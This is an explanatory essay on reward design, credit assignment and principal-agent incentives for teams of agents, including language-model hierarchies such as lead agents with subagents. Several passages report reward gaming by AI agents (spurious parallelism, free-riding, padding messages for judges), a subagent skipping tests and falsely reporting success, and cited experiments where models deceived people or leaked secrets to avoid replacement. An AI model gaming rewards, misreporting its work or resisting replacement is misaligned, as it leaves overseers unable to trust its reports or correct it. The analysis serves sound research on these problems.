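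A careless definition of success can keep the robot from ever reaching the goal, not just waste a few steps. Suppose the robot can also walk back to the first room, and the second sub-task ends when it either reaches the goal or leaves the second room. From most positions, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot returns to the first room. Its first sub-task there is to leave again, so it goes back and forth forever. Both sub-tasks succeed every time, so a supervisor that counted completed sub-tasks would record no failures.

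### Lazy agents

An obvious alternative is to reward every agent only for the system's result. Each agent's local objective is then G itself, so no agent can gain by hurting the system. But the agents may not be able to learn from this reward, because it doesn't show which of them were responsible for the result. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

The problem grows with the size of the team. Suppose each agent's reward is the sum of n agents' contributions, which vary independently and by equal amounts. One agent's behaviour then accounts for only 1/n of the variation in its reward. In a team of ten, the other agents account for 90% of the variation, so an agent would need roughly ten times as many trials to tell a good action from a bad one as it would if it saw only its own contribution.

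Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, point out that an agent may receive a reward for something a teammate did out of its sight, and so learn to repeat an irrelevant action. They also describe a "lazy agent" problem, using the example of a two-player soccer team rewarded for each goal. Once one player becomes the better scorer, a shot by the other usually turns out worse for the team. The weaker player learns to stop shooting, and so never gets the practice it needs to improve.

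Because the lazy player currently shoots badly, leaving the shots to its teammate is the right choice for the team, not a selfish one. But the team ends up with one scorer when it could have had two. This resembles diffusion of responsibility, except that the agent learned it during training and may carry it into jobs where it has no stronger teammate to rely on.

Sunehag and colleagues' remedy is to have the system learn how to divide the credit. Its estimate of the team's future reward is a sum of parts, one for each agent:

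Q_team ≈ Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_n

Each agent's part of the reward prediction depends only on what that agent has seen and done. Training adjusts the parts until their sum predicts the team's reward, without anyone specifying how much credit each agent deserves. In one task, two agents fetch items from the far side of a map, and the team earns 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. Each agent's part came to track that agent's own scoring, although the environment gave every point to the team as a whole.

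The researchers ran each version of their system ten times on each of seven two-player tasks. Versions that divided the credit did much better than agents learning separately from the team reward, and better than a single learner choosing both agents' actions. But when the two agents had to fetch items through a single narrow corridor, one of them still became lazy unless both used the same network weights. A sum also can't represent a situation in which one agent's best action depends on what another is choosing at the same moment. Difference rewards are another way to isolate an agent's contribution, but calculating them requires knowledge of the system's state that designers often lack.

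### Training one level at a time

Developers of language-model hierarchies face the same difficulty. Moonshot AI avoided part of it by training only the lead agent. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes an "agent swarm" in which the lead creates subagents and runs them in parallel. The subagents are fixed copies of an earlier version of the model, and training treats their reports like tool results. Moonshot's researchers reasoned that a final answer can be correct even if some subagents did their jobs poorly, or wrong even if some did them well.

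The lead's reward during training has three terms:

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

The main term, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. The second, r_parallel, rewards the lead for creating subagents, because without it the lead tended to do everything itself. But a lead can collect this bonus by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, which the researchers call "spurious parallelism". The third term, r_finish, therefore rewards sub-tasks that subagents actually complete. Both extra terms are local objectives for the lead, and a lead could presumably earn r_finish by handing out trivial jobs. The researchers reduced the weights on these two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so that by the end only the final result counted.

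They also limited the lead's time, measuring it so that the lead gained nothing from adding useless subagents. At each stage, the system counts the lead's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Splitting a 60-step job equally among three subagents cuts their share of the count to 20, but adding subagents doesn't lower the count unless it shortens the slowest one's work.

The swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, against 60.6% for the same model working alone. It raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch, which requires gathering many facts, and from 41.6% to 58.3% on Moonshot's own test of large tasks. On WideSearch it also reached a given level of performance 3 to 4.5 times faster. These comparisons don't separate the effect of training the lead from the effect of having subagents. Some of the BrowseComp gain may also come from something other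 than good coordination, because a single agent that discarded old material when its context filled up reached 74.9%.

The subagents' weights don't change, so they can't pick up a new local objective from this training, though they keep any habits they already had. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) also trains only the supervisor. Rewarding the supervisor for both its final answer and its process, such as calling the right subagents, worked better than rewarding the answer alone.

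Other developers train the subagents and leave the main agent fixed. In one example from the survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a search subagent receives a reward of 1 if the main agent reaches the correct answer using the documents the subagent found, and 0 otherwise. This shared reward is much less noisy than the one the soccer players receive, because the main agent isn't changing at the same time. The subagent can't raise its score with a search that looks thorough but doesn't help. However, it may adapt to the habits of that particular main agent.

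### Training both levels together

Training only one level leaves the other unable to adapt. Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, trained a main agent and a subagent together, as two separate models. Their method extends a common technique called Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the system makes several attempts at the same question and training reinforces the ones that scored above the group's average. The main agent's reward is 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a valid format. The subagent's reward has three parts:

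r_sub = 0.1 × valid format + 0.4 × main agent's correctness + 0.5 × judged quality of the sub-task

A language model supplies the last score. According to Hong and colleagues, putting too much weight on the final answer makes learning noisy, because a subagent that did well is penalized when the main agent fails elsewhere. If local quality counts for too much, the subagent can raise its score in ways that don't help the final answer.

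This can happen even with their chosen balance. If the judge scores reports from 0 to 1, a subagent earns 0.6 for a well-formatted report that scores 1 in a failed run, but only 0.5 for a report that scores 0 in a successful run. Such extremes may be rare, but they show that the subagent's reward can rank two outcomes in the opposite order from the system's objective.

On three tests of web research and general assistance, training both agents gave better results than training only the main one. During training, a single agent did worst. Hong and colleagues varied which agents they trained but not the weights, so their experiments don't establish that 0.4 and 0.5 are the right values. They also measured final performance, but not what the subagent does when its judged quality conflicts with the final answer.

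Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, based all reward on the final answer but changed how subagents share in it. In their system, one model acts as both the main agent and the subagents. During training, a separate judge, which is given the correct answer but not told whether the team succeeded, labels each subagent's report helpful, harmful or neutral. If a run does better than average, training reinforces everything in it except the harmful reports. If it does worse than average, training discourages everything except the helpful reports.

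In a failed run, a subagent can therefore avoid blame but can't earn reward by impressing the judge, which Hong and colleagues' formula allows. The next table compares this method with three alternatives on BrowseComp. All three reinforcement-learning versions started from the same model, which had first learned by imitating examples. The last column counts steps along the slowest branch, much as Moonshot does.

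| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
| Lead agent only | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
| Both, shared credit | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
| Both, credit filtered by the judge | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

The row for shared credit is the clearest evidence here that a common reward can make language-model subagents worse at their jobs. After this training, their reports were helpful less often and harmful slightly more often. The judge had no influence on the training in this version, so the subagents can't simply have learned to suit or annoy it. In the last row, they may have learned to suit the judge, because the labels that guided training also measure its success. But in that row the share of correct answers also rose, and the system needed far fewer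 steps.

The gain in accuracy is small, however. Before any of this training, the same model scored 58.0% with subagents and 59.0% without them, so delegation didn't help it. Imitation raised the score with subagents to 72.5%, and the best reinforcement-learning method added only one point, which could be chance. That method's advantage over shared credit is larger, at 2.49 points, partly because shared credit lowered the score.

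Training the lead alone also lowered the score, unlike in Hong and colleagues' experiments. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because one model played both roles. Updating it as the lead also changed the subagents, so the lead in the finished system worked with subagents it had never practised with. Hong and colleagues didn't have this problem because they used two separate models.

*JHiMA-WebRL* (2026), a method for training agents to use websites, also gives a reward only at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. It tries several plans for each task and calculates separate credit for the agent that writes the plan and the agent that carries it out. A single score for each run can't separate their contributions, since a good plan may fail because of a misplaced click. *Cognitive Kernel-Pro* (2025) trains its main agent on feedback about both sub-goals and the whole task. It puts the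 two on comparable scales before combining them, which should help prevent one from outweighing the other.

### Gaming the reward

Any extra reward that helps agents learn also gives them something to exploit. In a survey of such training methods, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Chenchen Zhang (2026) lists five recurring problems. One is the spurious parallelism that Moonshot's researchers tried to prevent. Another is free-riding, in which an agent contributes almost nothing but receives an equal share of a team reward. The other three come from rewarding particular steps. Agents write longer messages when a judge scores them, and make needless tool calls when successful calls earn a reward. If the judge is a language model from the same family as the agent, the two can drift together until the judge's scores carry no information.

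Developers have found partial remedies. Some methods reward a tool call only if it contributed to the final result. Another trains its critic against a program that checks mathematical proofs, so that the critic's standard doesn't depend on another model's output. But Zhang found that every combination of rewards in the survey used weights set by hand rather than adjusted automatically. Moonshot hasn't published the schedule by which it removed its two extra terms.

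The evidence on gaming is also uneven. Moonshot's report explains why spurious parallelism is a danger but gives no figures for how often it happened, and the lead agent, rather than a subagent, was exploiting its reward. Wu and colleagues measured the quality of subagents' reports directly, but they define a harmful report as a misleading one, and a misleading report may come from a bad search as easily as from an attempt to score well.

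Larger systems may have more trouble than these experiments suggest. A single reward at the end of a run becomes harder to learn from as the number of decisions grows, because each decision accounts for less of the result. Zhang notes that most academic methods train on runs of up to about a hundred steps, whereas Moonshot reports up to 1,500 steps for Kimi K2.5 and 4,000 for K2.6. A method that assigns credit well in short runs may do much worse in runs that long.

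## Reward rules that tie a sub-unit's gain to the system's gain

Rewarding an agent only for its sub-task can encourage actions that harm the system. If the reward depends only on the system's result, the agent can't easily tell how its own actions contributed. Wolpert and Tumer wanted a private reward that avoids both problems. It should be factored, meaning that any action that raises the agent's own reward also raises the system's reward, G. It should also be learnable, meaning that it depends mostly on the agent's own actions, so the agent can detect their effect.

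Giving every agent G as its reward meets the first requirement but not the second. Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes this credit assignment problem as a poor signal-to-noise ratio.

### The difference reward

Their solution pays an agent the system's result minus what the result would have been if the agent had taken some default action and the others had acted as they did:

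D_i(z) = G(z) − G(z with agent i's action replaced by the default)

To see that this reward is factored, take two courses of events, z and z′, that differ only in what agent i does. The second term replaces i's action with the same default in both cases, and the other agents' actions are the same too. The term therefore has the same value in both cases and cancels:

D_i(z) − D_i(z′) = G(z) − G(z′)

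If agent i alone changes its action, its reward changes by exactly as much as G does. This holds for any default, and for any other subtracted term that agent i can't influence. In the earlier example of the renamed function, if the default is to keep the old name, the subagent's reward for renaming is −5, the change in passing tests across the whole program. When only its own module's tests counted, the reward was +1.

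The subtraction also removes noise. If G is a sum of independent contributions, the other agents' contributions appear in both terms and cancel. In a team of ten, an agent's own behaviour accounts for all the variation in its reward instead of a tenth. Some noise remains if the contributions affect one another. Wolpert and Tumer called their version the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

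### Four teams and a test machine

Suppose four teams of agents need somewhere to run their tests. Each team can use a private machine, which earns it 3 points, or a shared machine, which is faster but slows down as more teams use it. If n teams use the shared machine, each of them earns 10 − 2n points. G is the total number of points earned by all four teams.

| Users of the shared machine | Value to each user | G | Each user's own gain over a private machine | Each user's difference reward |
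|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12 | – | – |
| 1 | 8 | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 1 | −3 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | −1 | −7 |

If each team considers only its own points, a third team joins the first two because it gets 4 points by sharing the machine and 3 by staying out. A fourth would get only 2 by joining, so it stays out. G is then 15, but it would be 18 if only two teams shared the machine.

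The difference reward, with the private machine as the default, corrects this. The third team gains 1 point by joining but lowers each of the two existing users' scores by 2, so its reward is 1 − 4 = −3 and it stays out. The second team gains 3 points and lowers the first user's score by 2, so its reward is 1 and it joins. The rule doesn't determine which two teams use the shared machine, and too many may still join if they choose at the same time.

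The teams' points always add up to G, yet G falls when each team pursues only its own points. A designer therefore needs to check more than whether the private rewards sum to the system's result. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) makes the same point with a larger problem of this kind. In its simulation, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights a week to visit a bar. A night's total reward is highest when six agents come and much lower when the bar is crowded. The agents learn only from their rewards on earlier visits.

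In a typical run, the bar's total reward in week 2,000 was 3.25 when each agent received an equal share of its own night's reward, 6.01 when each received G, and 13.05 when each received the difference reward. Agents given an equal share spread themselves evenly over the week, which overcrowded every night. Agents given G eventually found the best arrangement, but it took them about 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long as with the difference reward. The difference reward also required less information, since each agent needed to know only how many others came on its own night.

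In the best arrangement, six agents came on each of six nights and the other 132 all came on the seventh. Because G is the sum of the nightly rewards, it is highest when one night is overcrowded so that the others stay pleasant. The difference reward leads agents to increase G, whether or not the result is fair to them.

Although any default keeps the reward factored, some defaults are easier to learn from. Tumer and Wolpert tested this with 100 agents, each deciding whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set so that the devices' errors would cancel. The best version of the reward subtracted the average result over the agent's possible actions instead of the result of one fixed action. With 1,000 agents, it beat a simple search method by a factor of up to twenty. The version that used a fixed action didn't benefit from the extra devices in the same way.

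### Groves and Clarke payments

Economists arrived at almost the same formula while studying how to get honest reports from sub-units that know more than their head. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) considers a firm whose semi-autonomous sub-units are linked only through the head's decisions, such as how to divide a scarce resource. The head bases these decisions on reports from the sub-units' managers, and a manager who cares only about their own sub-unit's profit may send a false report to get a larger share.

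Groves lets each manager keep the sub-unit's profit and adds a payment equal to the profit that the head expects the other sub-units to make, given everyone's reports, minus a constant. The manager's total is then the whole firm's expected profit minus that constant, so a false report that leads to a worse decision for the firm also leaves the manager worse off. The head doesn't have to know whether the reports are accurate.

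Endriss (2006), in *Mechanism Design*, gives the general form:

payment to i = value to the others − h_i

Here h_i can be anything that doesn't depend on i's report. It serves the same purpose as the second term of the difference reward, which agent i can't influence either. The economist Edward Clarke's version sets h_i to the most the others could have achieved without i, so each participant pays for the loss it causes the others.

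Suppose a lead agent assigns two places on the shared test machine according to how much each team says a place is worth. The lead deducts a Clarke charge of 3 points from each team that gets a place, because without that team, another team would have had the place and scored 6 points instead of 3. Suppose also that a place is worth 5 points to one team and 6 to each of the others. If that team tells the truth, it stays on its private machine and has 3 points. If it exaggerates and wins a place, it has 5 − 3 = 2 points. The lie leaves both the team and the system 1 point worse off.

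The difference reward implies a lower charge of 2, the slowdown that one user causes the other, because it assumes the place would have stayed empty, while the Clarke charge assumes the lead would have filled it. Both charges give the team the right incentive, because what the team says or does affects the charge only by determining whether it gets a place.

Groves compared his rule with two familiar ones. A fixed wage paid only for correct decisions requires the head to know which decisions were correct. Profit sharing requires the head to know only the total profit, but one manager's mistake then reduces everyone's pay. Groves's rule protects each manager's pay from other managers' decisions, though not from their false reports. The rule would suit a lead agent that can't judge its subagents' specialist work. But his proof assumes that a sub-unit's profit depends only on its own manager's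 decisions and the head's, which isn't true of coding agents that can break each other's modules.

### Teams that divide exactly what they produce

Under Clarke's rule, the lead collects 6 points from the two users of the machine and can't simply hand them back, because a refund that depended on the teams' reports could restore the incentive to lie. According to Duke University's lecture slides *Mechanism design*, money generally has to leave the system under such rules. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) identifies a similar problem in teams whose members know the total output but not how hard each of them worked. If such a team always divides exactly what it produces, no division rule can in general give every member an efficient incentive.

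Suppose each of four members can do extra work that takes 6 points of effort and adds 10 points to the team's output. All four should do it, but with an equal split, each member gets back only 2.5 of the 10 points it adds, so none of them will.

An uneven split doesn't help. To stop one member from shirking, the rule must cut that member's pay by at least 6 when output falls from 40 to 30. But output doesn't show who shirked, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by at least 6. That is a total cut of at least 24, when output has fallen by only 10. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) proves the general case, in which members can adjust their effort by any amount. At the efficient level, the last bit of effort costs a member exactly what it adds to output. To deter all n members from withholding that effort, total pay would have to fall by n times the lost output.

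Letting an outsider keep part of the output can solve the problem. Suppose each member receives 8 points if output reaches 40 and nothing if it doesn't. If the others work, a member ends up with 2 points by working and none by shirking. If the others don't work, its effort is wasted, so it is also stable for nobody to work. The outsider keeps 8 points when everyone works but 30 when one member shirks, so it should not be able to cause a failure. Holmstrom saw the need for such an outsider as a reason for firms to have owners who don't do the work.

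Later work qualified the result. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that the outsider's scheme can fail if the members dislike risk. *Joint Production in Teams* finds that a team can usually divide all of its output among its members and still work efficiently if it measures that output in enough separate ways. For four members who each choose one level of effort, two measures are enough.

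In training, a designer can ignore Holmstrom's constraint, because rewards are only numbers and all four agents can be credited with the full 10 points. Groves observed that payments used as "success indicators" needn't add up to a fixed total. But a designer of learning agents lacks information about who contributed what. The constraint does apply when sub-units divide something real, such as a fixed computing budget or a fee split between agents with different owners.

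### Mixing self, team and system rewards

A designer who can't calculate a difference reward can instead mix simpler rewards in fixed proportions. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, give each agent three weights that add up to 1, which they call its credo:

reward = ψ × own reward + φ × team's average reward + ω × everyone's average reward

They tested it in a game called Cleanup, with six agents in three teams of two. An agent earns a point for each apple it picks, but apples grow only if some agents clean a river, which earns no points. The researchers tried 21 combinations of weights and ran each eight times. Purely selfish agents did worst. The table shows four of the other combinations.

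| Self (ψ) | Team (φ) | System (ω) | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |

Full sharing left no conflict between an agent's reward and the system's, but the average reward was 33% higher when each agent weighted its own reward at 0.2 and the system's at 0.8.

The agents' division of labour explains the difference. With full sharing, four agents typically cleaned and only two picked apples. The cleaners received so much reward from the pickers that they never learned to pick, much like the lazy agents in the soccer example. With a weight of 0.2 on their own reward, two agents cleaned and four picked. A high team weight also worked because two of the teams each learned to supply one cleaner and one picker.

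Six agents that found the best policy under the shared reward would have earned at least as much as any others, so this result doesn't make partial selfishness a better goal. Radke and colleagues suspect that sharing reward among more agents makes it harder for each to learn what its own actions achieve. A personal stake makes the signal clearer but introduces some misalignment. A difference reward might give the clearer signal without the misalignment, but they didn't test one.

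Full sharing also did best in the other game, where 25 agents in five teams met in random pairs and chose whether to help each other. An agent that helped lost 1 point and gave its partner 5. Agents that shared rewards with everyone learned to help everyone, and selfish agents learned to help no one. Agents that shared rewards only with their team came to help almost everyone, including members of other teams, although they could have gained by refusing. Such helping became less common when the helper lost more points. In both games, every agent in a run had the same weights, so the results don't show what happens when one team is more selfish than the rest.

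### How much sharing is enough

Willis, Du and colleagues calculated the minimum sharing that makes cooperation rational in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023). Before the game, each agent commits to keeping a proportion s of its earnings and giving the rest to the others. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects gains 1 point, and the other player loses 3. After sharing, the defector keeps s of the point it gained but loses 3(1 − s), its share of the other player's 3 points. Cooperating is therefore better for a player when s is below 3/4, so each player has to give away just over a quarter of its earnings.

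How much of its own reward each player can keep depends on who affects whom. If cooperation by any of n players benefits all the others equally, each can keep at most 3/(n + 2), which is 3/5 for three players and 1/4 for ten. But if each player's cooperation helps just one neighbour, and the neighbour shares its reward with that player alone, everyone can keep 3/4 however large the group is. A network with one player at its centre, the closest to a hierarchy under a lead agent, is as demanding as the first case, because the central player has to divide its reward among all the others to give them a reason to cooperate.

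On the shared test machine, equal sharing keeps the third team out if the fraction s that each team keeps of its own points is less than 4/7. By joining, the third team would gain s but lose (1 − s)/3 for each of the 4 points the others would lose. Like the difference reward, equal sharing doesn't determine which two teams use the machine. Willis and colleagues found the same problem in a game that has its best outcome when exactly two of three players cooperate. The players had to agree on their roles beforehand and then adopt unequal transfers to match.

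The method relies on binding agreements, a currency that everyone values equally, and players who act rationally on their incentives. Even then, a player who expects the others to give way may refuse to sign. An operator who owns all the agents can impose the transfers, so refusal matters more when the agents have different owners. Finding the smallest transfers takes about three times as long with each added player. The computation took 86 seconds on a laptop for seventeen players, and if that growth continued, it would take more than four years for thirty.

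### Counterfactual credit in language-model teams

To calculate a difference reward, a designer must know what would have happened otherwise. In a team of language models that communicate only in text, the designer can find this out by running the alternative. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, do this with a method called C3, which returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, has the same agent write several alternatives, and has the rest of the team finish the job from each one. A message's credit is its average final reward minus the average for the other alternatives. This is close to Tumer and Wolpert's best version, except that the later agents respond afresh to each message.

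The usual alternative to C3 is a critic, a model trained to predict how well a message will turn out. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on a pair of agents, one that planned a solution and one that carried it out. They ran each candidate message 16 times as a reference. With four runs per message, C3's ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. The critic's correlation was 0.29.

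A two-agent team trained with C3 also scored 8.28 points higher on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, than one trained with MAGRPO, the stronger of the two methods C3 was compared with. The advantage held across five training runs. This is direct evidence that counterfactual credit helps language-model agents learn, although the team was small and the answers were easy to check.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the team's result with what it would have been without the agent. This often improved two-agent teams on mathematics problems, but the gains varied between models and datasets. Chen and colleagues point out that deleting an agent changes what the later agents read, which shifts the credit of every message at that point by the same amount. The ranking of those messages stays the same, as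 the theory predicts for any default, but the shift differs from agent to agent, so the scores are a poor guide to which agent contributed more.

Other researchers use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's result. Each agent's share is the amount it adds when it joins the group, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) emphasizes that this share can be negative if the team does better without the agent. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies Shapley credit to systems in which a planner directs workers. It reports average improvements of 23.66% over single agents and 14.05% over other multi-agent methods across four tests of question answering and web research.

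Shapley shares always add up to the group's result, but they are not factored. In the test machine example, three users produce 3 points more than four private machines would, and because the users are interchangeable, each gets a Shapley share of 1. The third team therefore still gains by joining, and the outcome is the same as with selfish choice. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses Shapley shares to bring self-interested language-model agents closer to a common goal, and this works in its two-agent example. It can't work in every case, because a fair division of a result doesn't always reward the action that would improve it.

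The two rules also differ when agents duplicate each other's work. If two reviewers report the same fault, the difference reward gives neither any credit, because the other would still have found it. Shapley credit splits the reward between them. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) uses Shapley credit this way for agents that audit documents, and penalizes each agent for its own wrong claims. The difference reward would give the same penalty if every wrong claim does separate harm.

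### Where these rules fail

Counterfactual comparisons can take too much computation. Chen and colleagues' reliability tests used four alternatives for each message and ran each alternative four times. At that rate, assigning credit to every step of a 1,500-step run, the length Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.5, would take 24,000 partial reruns. If the number of runs is small and fixed, the comparison soon becomes impossible, because eight runs spread over five messages leave fewer than two alternatives for each. In Zhang's survey of training methods for language-model teams, C3 was the only method that estimated the counterfactual value of single messages.

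Some alternatives can't be run at all. C3 is exact only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, or if the system can draw the missing parts again at random. If a subagent has sent an email or deleted a customer's files, restoring the text won't undo that. A designer could simulate the outside world, but the credit would then be only as accurate as the simulation.

A mistake in G passes into every agent's reward. In the consulting experiment, a bank asked for higher profits, and some agents objected to proposals that would exploit poorer customers. If G had measured only profit, an agent whose objection led to a less profitable plan would have received a negative difference reward. The agent would have learned in training not to object, and it would have learned this faster with more accurate credit assignment.

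The guarantee also covers only one agent changing its behaviour at a time. Two users of the test machine each earn a difference reward of 1. If one leaves, the other's reward rises to 5, so a pair that can share rewards gains 3 points in total by agreeing that one will leave, while G falls from 18 to 17.

Most language-model agents receive no reward while they work. Their weights stay fixed, and a reward of −3 stated in the prompt is only text. Whether that text keeps a third team off the machine depends on how training has taught the model to respond to such statements. A builder can use these rules during training and hope the habits carry over to the job. The lead agent can also do the calculation itself and assign the machine to two teams, but then it has to know what the machine is worth to each team. Groves designed his payments to draw out that information.

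## What a supervisor cannot see or measure, and how contracts respond

A lead agent depends on its teams to answer honestly when it asks how much a test machine is worth to them, and to do the work they report. Economists study both kinds of dependence as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who may have different aims and who knows or does things the principal can't observe. In a hierarchy, the lead is the principal of its subagents, and the operator is the principal of the lead.

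Before work begins, a subagent may accept a database migration even though it has information that the attempt is likely to fail. This is hidden information, and economists call the resulting problem adverse selection. Once it has the job, the subagent may skip the slow tests and report that everything passed. This is hidden action, which leads to moral hazard.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply principal-agent theory to language models in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They argue that a lead has less information than its subagents because each subagent has its own context window and reports selectively, and because a model's weights are too hard to interpret for the lead to use them to predict its behaviour.

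Rauba and colleagues argue that larger context windows would not solve this, because models lose track of information in long contexts and because, much as Garg argued, a lead that read everything would have little reason to delegate. Their argument is weaker against using a separate monitor that reads the transcripts and alerts the lead only when something looks wrong.

They also argue that hidden information does no harm if subagents report truthfully and share the lead's aims. That is too optimistic, because a truthful subagent may leave out a detail that nobody told it was important. They cite experiments in which models deceived people or leaked secrets, in some cases to avoid being replaced, as evidence that aims can conflict. Those experiments involved conflicts between a model and the people overseeing it, so they are only indirect evidence about subagents and their leads.

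### A bonus for finding gold

Rauba and colleagues illustrate hidden action with a goldmine worker who can work hard or shirk. The owner sees only how much gold is found. A good result is worth $2,000 and a bad one $500. Hard work raises the probability of a good result from 1/3 to 2/3. A payment of w dollars gives the worker √w units of utility, so each extra dollar matters less than the last. Hard work lowers the worker's utility by 10 units.

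Under a fixed wage, the worker gains nothing by working hard. The worker in this example also can't quit, so the owner pays nothing and expects a profit of 1/3 × $2,000 + 2/3 × $500 = $1,000. Rauba and colleagues then add a $100 bonus for a good result. If the worker responds by working hard, the owner's expected profit rises to 2/3 × $1,900 + 1/3 × $500, or about $1,433.

With these numbers, however, the worker would still shirk. The bonus is worth √100 = 10 units, and hard work raises the chance of getting it by only 1/3. The worker would therefore gain 3⅓ units from working hard but lose 10 to the effort. To make hard work worthwhile, the bonus has to be worth 30 units, which takes $900. The $100 bonus is enough only if the worker loses 3⅓ units or less to the effort.

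| Cost of hard work to the worker | Smallest bonus that works | Expected profit with that bonus | Expected profit without a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3⅓ units | $100 | $1,433 | $1,000 |
| 10 units | $900 | $900 | $1,000 |

At the original cost of 10 units, the owner does better to pay nothing and accept the shirking. An owner who could see the effort would pay only $100 for hard work and expect to keep $1,500 − $100 = $1,400. The agency loss is therefore $400, and no bonus can recover it.

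The bonus has to be so large partly because the amount of gold is weak evidence of effort. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with better evidence. The action the principal wants costs the agent 0.8 and has a 90% chance of producing a good outcome, which is worth about 1.56 to the principal. The free alternative has a 10% chance of producing it. In a single step, a payment of 1 for the good outcome is just enough to get the agent to choose the action the principal wants, and it raises the principal's expected profit from about 0.16 to 0.5. A lead agent may therefore gain more by improving its evidence, for instance by running the tests itself, than by offering a larger reward.

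### Work that nobody counts

Measuring one part of a job better can make matters worse if another part stays unmeasured. Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between adding features, which the lead can count, and integrating them with the rest of the system, which the lead can't measure. The system's value is the hours spent on features multiplied by the hours spent on integration.

| Hours on features | Hours on integration | Value of the system |
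|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |

If the lead rewards features alone, the agent spends all ten hours on them and the system is worth nothing. A larger reward doesn't help, because even if it induced the agent to work fourteen hours, the system would be worth 14 × 0 = 0.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract when part of a job can't be measured. In their example, a homeowner hiring a builder for remodelling can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured part. Among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a proportion of measured performance, the best proportion is then zero, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

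The proof assumes that the builder will do some work without extra pay and doesn't care how that work is divided between tasks. The owner can then ask for a sensible division, just as a lead that attaches no reward to features can ask its agent for five hours of each kind of work. But any reward for finishing on time, however small, gives the builder a reason to neglect everything else.

Some reward is worthwhile when the two kinds of work compete less directly. If the agent doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula amounts to this:

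reward for an hour of measured work = value of that hour − value of the unmeasured work it displaces

At the even split in the example, another hour on either kind of work adds 5 points. An hour on features takes an hour away from integration, so the best reward for features is 5 − 5 = 0. If it took away less than an hour, the reward should be positive. If writing features made integration easier, the reward should exceed the value of the features.

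Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote during a dispute over whether to pay American teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

The principal can also give the two kinds of work to different agents, rewarding one strongly for the work it can measure and leaving the other on a fixed wage. If one agent spends five hours on integration and a reward gets the other to spend eight on features, the system is worth 40. Dividing the work isn't possible when the qualities belong to the same piece of work, such as speed and care. The features agent might also write code that is hard to integrate, since another agent would have to integrate it.

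A principal can also rule out competing activities instead of rewarding the desired one. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the rules should be strictest where performance is hardest to measure. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom during working hours than an official on a fixed salary, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to work. By this reasoning, a builder who can't measure a subagent's work well should restrict its tools more tightly.

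Evidence from firms fits the theory. In the American electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a company employed its own salespeople or used independent agents was how hard the company found it to measure each person's sales. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of any extra sales, while managers of similar restaurants owned by the same chains typically got no explicit performance pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this difference arises because franchisees also own the long-term value of the business, so they have a reason to look after it. These are correlations, though, and the companies may have had other reasons for their choices.

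### Influence activities

The lead may also depend on its sub-units for the information it uses to divide a budget. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied "influence activities", in which members of an organization spend effort swaying its decisions in their own favour. A sub-unit can do this without lying, by reporting its best results first, preparing a flattering forecast, or asking repeatedly until the lead gives in.

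Suppose an hour of work by either of two sub-units adds 3 points to the system's result. An hour spent improving a budget request adds nothing, but it moves computing time worth 5 points from the other sub-unit to the one asking. Each sub-unit therefore gains 2 points by spending an hour on its request instead of on work. If both spend two hours on requests, the transfers cancel and the system loses 4 × 3 = 12 points. Neither gains by stopping alone, because it would gain 6 points from the extra work but lose 10 points of computing time.

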